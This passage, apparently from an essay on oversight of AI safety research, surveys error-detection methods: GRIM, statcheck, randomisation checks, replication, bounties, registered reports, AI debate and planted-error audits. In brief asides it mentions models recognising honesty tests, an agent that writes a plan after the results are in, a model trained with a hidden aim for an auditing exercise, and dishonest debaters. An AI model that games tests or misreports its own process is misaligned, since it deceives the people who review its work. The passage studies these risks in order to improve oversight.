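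AI that can write millions of lines of proof may weaken the objection about size, although there are theoretical limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that checking even simple properties of one idealised type of language model can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. That is a worst case, and many systems may be easier to check. But longer proofs don't help with the second objection, because a proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and in alignment people often doubt the assumptions.

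### Arithmetic tests of reported numbers

Simple arithmetic can reveal an impossible result without the original data. The GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") applies to averages of whole numbers. Suppose 20 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 and a paper reports a mean of 3.48. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.48 = 69.6. A total of 69 would give 3.45 and 70 would give 3.50, so 3.48 is impossible. With 25 people, the answers could add up to 87 and give 3.48, so the paper may have reported the wrong number of people.

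With 20 people, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible means, so the GRIM test would catch a random typing mistake in the decimals about 80% of the time. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test catches nothing. *The GRIM Test* looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to only 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean. It obtained the data for nine articles and found a reporting error in all nine. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, says that an impossible mean usually reflects carelessness and only rarely dishonesty.

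A free program called statcheck does something similar for significance tests. It finds results written in psychology's standard format, such as "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", recalculates the p-value from the other numbers, and compares it with the reported one. It accepts this example, even though the recalculated p-value is .055, because 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which would give .0498.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found results it could read in 16,695. Half of those articles had at least one p-value that didn't match the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether a result was significant. Journals had published all of these articles, so reviewers had either missed the errors or let them through.

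Statcheck's main weakness is that it can't read every result. It found only 67.5% of the results in a hand-checked sample, mostly because it skips tables and unusual formats. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that validation studies put its detection rate above 83% and its false alarm rate below 4%. If that detection rate holds for the results it can read, statcheck would catch a little over half of all mismatched p-values with almost no effort.

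When a trial assigns treatments at random, the groups should differ slightly at the start in characteristics such as age and weight. Groups that are much too alike or much too different suggest that something went wrong. In 2017 John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, checked for this in 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. In 43 of the 5,015 unretracted trials, the reported figures had a probability below one in 10¹⁵ if the groups had been properly randomised.

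Carlisle's method flagged a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The investigators then discovered that staff had not randomised all the participants properly, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper and published a corrected version. The BMJ's reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other major error, but only because the test papers described it. The Spanish paper described a proper randomisation, so its reviewers saw no sign of the error. Carlisle's method can also raise false alarms, for example when authors mislabel standard errors as standard deviations, and it does not check how researchers measured the outcome.

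Some of these checks would carry over to AI safety papers. For example, a model can't score 84% on 40 questions, because 33 correct answers give 82.5% and 34 give 85%. But authors often average several runs or use thousands of questions, and then almost any figure is possible. Few machine-learning papers report results in the format that statcheck reads. AI reviewers already find most numerical errors, so the main advantage of arithmetic tests is that they don't raise false alarms, as long as someone enters the right numbers.

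### Re-running and repeating the work

Journals could refuse to accept a paper until someone else has run its code and got the same numbers. This would catch results that don't come from the code, missing files, and analyses that work only on the author's computer. SCORE reproduced results much more often when papers had shared both data and code, which suggests that the rule would be practical if authors had to submit both.

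AI agents can do much of this work. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce results from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, given their code and data. The best agent at first completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code scored about 95% after the researchers corrected grading mistakes. They declared the benchmark solved, and agents have improved since then.

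However, rerunning faulty code produces the same faulty numbers. The AI Scientist's workshop paper, whose training and test data overlapped, would have passed a reproduction check. To catch such an error, a second team has to write its own code from the paper's description and collect new data. This would also show whether the description left out something essential.

An independent replication can be much more selective than a reviewer. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 papers report an effect that doesn't exist. Replicating every paper with 90% power would confirm about 630 of the 700 real effects. It would also confirm about 2.5% of the false ones by chance, which is seven or eight papers. Of the accepted papers, 1.2% would be wrong, compared with 12.5% when reviewers catch 70% of errors. This works only if the second team's measure is sound. If both teams use an honesty test that the model recognises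 as a test, the replication will confirm the wrong conclusion.

The price of replicating a paper may soon matter less. The Institute for Replication averages 13 working days per paper. At $150 an hour, human researchers would cost about $15,600 for that time, more than ten times the cost of three reviews. An agent at $4 an hour would cost about $400 for the same hours, plus any computing the experiments need. But two agents built on the same model might make the same mistake, so a journal would do better to use a different model from the one the authors used.

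Alignment researchers rarely do any of this. Navaie calculates from the pilot sample of ten papers that probably no more than about 28% of alignment papers cite an independent check of their central claim.

### Paying for errors and reviewing plans

Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. In 2024 Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern started a programme called ERROR that does the same for influential scientific papers. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a paper, its data and its code, and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The authors also receive a small payment for taking part.

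ERROR still depends on a person noticing mistakes, but that person has more material, more time and a reason to keep looking. Authors have to agree before the work begins, and those who suspect their work is flawed may refuse, so such a programme can't show how common errors are in the literature. A developer could avoid this problem in its own safety research by offering a bounty on every paper that a deployment decision relies on.

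In a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis for review before they collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. There are no results yet, so the reviewers can't go easier on a paper whose result they like, as the orthopaedic reviewers in Emerson's study seem to have done. They can also get a flaw such as biased randomisation fixed before the study starts.

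Registered reports have their largest effect on selective reporting. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

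Registered reports can't prevent coding mistakes made after the review, and they suit planned tests better than open-ended exploration. An AI agent may also finish an experiment in an hour, and nobody will want to wait weeks for reviewers to approve the plan. The agent could also run the experiment first and then write a plan to match the results. To rule that out, a journal would need the agent's complete logs or would have to run the approved experiment itself.

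### Debate

The checks above all need something definite to compare the paper with. Debate is meant for questions that a person can't settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying would be a losing strategy because an equally capable opponent could point to the step where the argument fails. The judge would then only have to assess that step.

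In the original theory of debate, a judge who can do only quick calculations could correctly answer problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, if both debaters played perfectly and had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents versions in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win, even against a dishonest one with far more. This is the theorem that Google DeepMind formalized in Lean.

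The theorem also covers arguments that depend on uncertain human judgements. The number *K* measures how fragile such an argument is. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most a small amount ε, the conclusion's probability shifts by at most *K*ε. With *K* = 5, shifts of one percentage point in the judgements can move the conclusion's probability by up to five points. The judge's work grows with *K*², not with the argument's length, so a judge can handle a long argument if no small group of judgements can overturn it. A safety assessment that rests on one shared assumption would have a high *K*.

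Experiments have given debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged debates about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), weaker models judged debates on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

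The mixed result may be more relevant to safety research, because a reviewer can usually read all of an alignment paper and the difficulty is knowing what it implies. Both experiments also used much weaker models than today's, and current models could be better at exposing errors in a debate or better at defending them.

Bowkis and colleagues object that breaking a question into smaller ones helps only if people can answer the smaller ones, and some will still be hard. For example, a judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about the next real one. They also object that experts could disagree about that, while existing debate methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer.

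Their other objection is that nobody has a good way to recombine the answers when the evidence is correlated. In the earlier example of ten studies with a shared method, a judge could assess every study correctly and still be far too confident that the model was safe. A debater could win by pointing out the shared weakness, but only if it could identify the flaw and convince the judge.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture what the collection taught, which would leave people much less to check. Researchers would score the new studies by how well another agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, new studies with a perfect score would reproduce it.

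### Planting errors as a routine audit

None of these checks shows how well an organisation's own review process works. A safety team could measure this by regularly mixing alignment papers with known flaws into the ones its reviewers receive, and keeping a running estimate of the share they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and managers record how many the screeners catch.

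No alignment journal or AI company appears to have published such an audit. The BMJ's experiments and the 2026 tests of AI reviewers were separate studies, and most of their participants were not making real decisions. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. These teams knew there was something to find, so the exercise did not test whether people would notice a flaw in a paper they had no reason to doubt. Bowkis and colleagues list as future work an exercise that would hide errors in a collection of papers and record which kinds get past each type of review.

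The audit would have to be large to support a strong claim. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 78%, which is enough to distinguish them from reviewers who catch 95%. But an assessment that needed 20 sound papers required a detection rate of about 99.5% when 30% of submissions were flawed. For the organiser to be 95% confident that reviewers exceed that rate, they would have to catch every one of about 600 planted flawed papers. With three human reviews per paper, this would cost about $750,000. AI reviewers could do it for a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of creating convincing flaws and checking that they are real.

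Reviewers should know that audits take place, but not which papers are part of one. The organiser would need to include unaltered copies of some papers, so that reviewers couldn't do well by rejecting everything. The organiser would also need to withdraw every planted paper before anyone cited it. If planted papers reached the internet, future AI reviewers might learn the answers in training.

The hardest errors to include in an audit are the ones nobody has thought of, because its designers may share the reviewers' false assumptions. Organisers could partly get around this by taking real papers whose serious flaws experts missed until after publication, and giving them to AI reviewers trained before those flaws were discovered. Alignment research is young and has few such cases, but every flaw that someone finds in a published safety paper could become a test for the next generation of reviewers.
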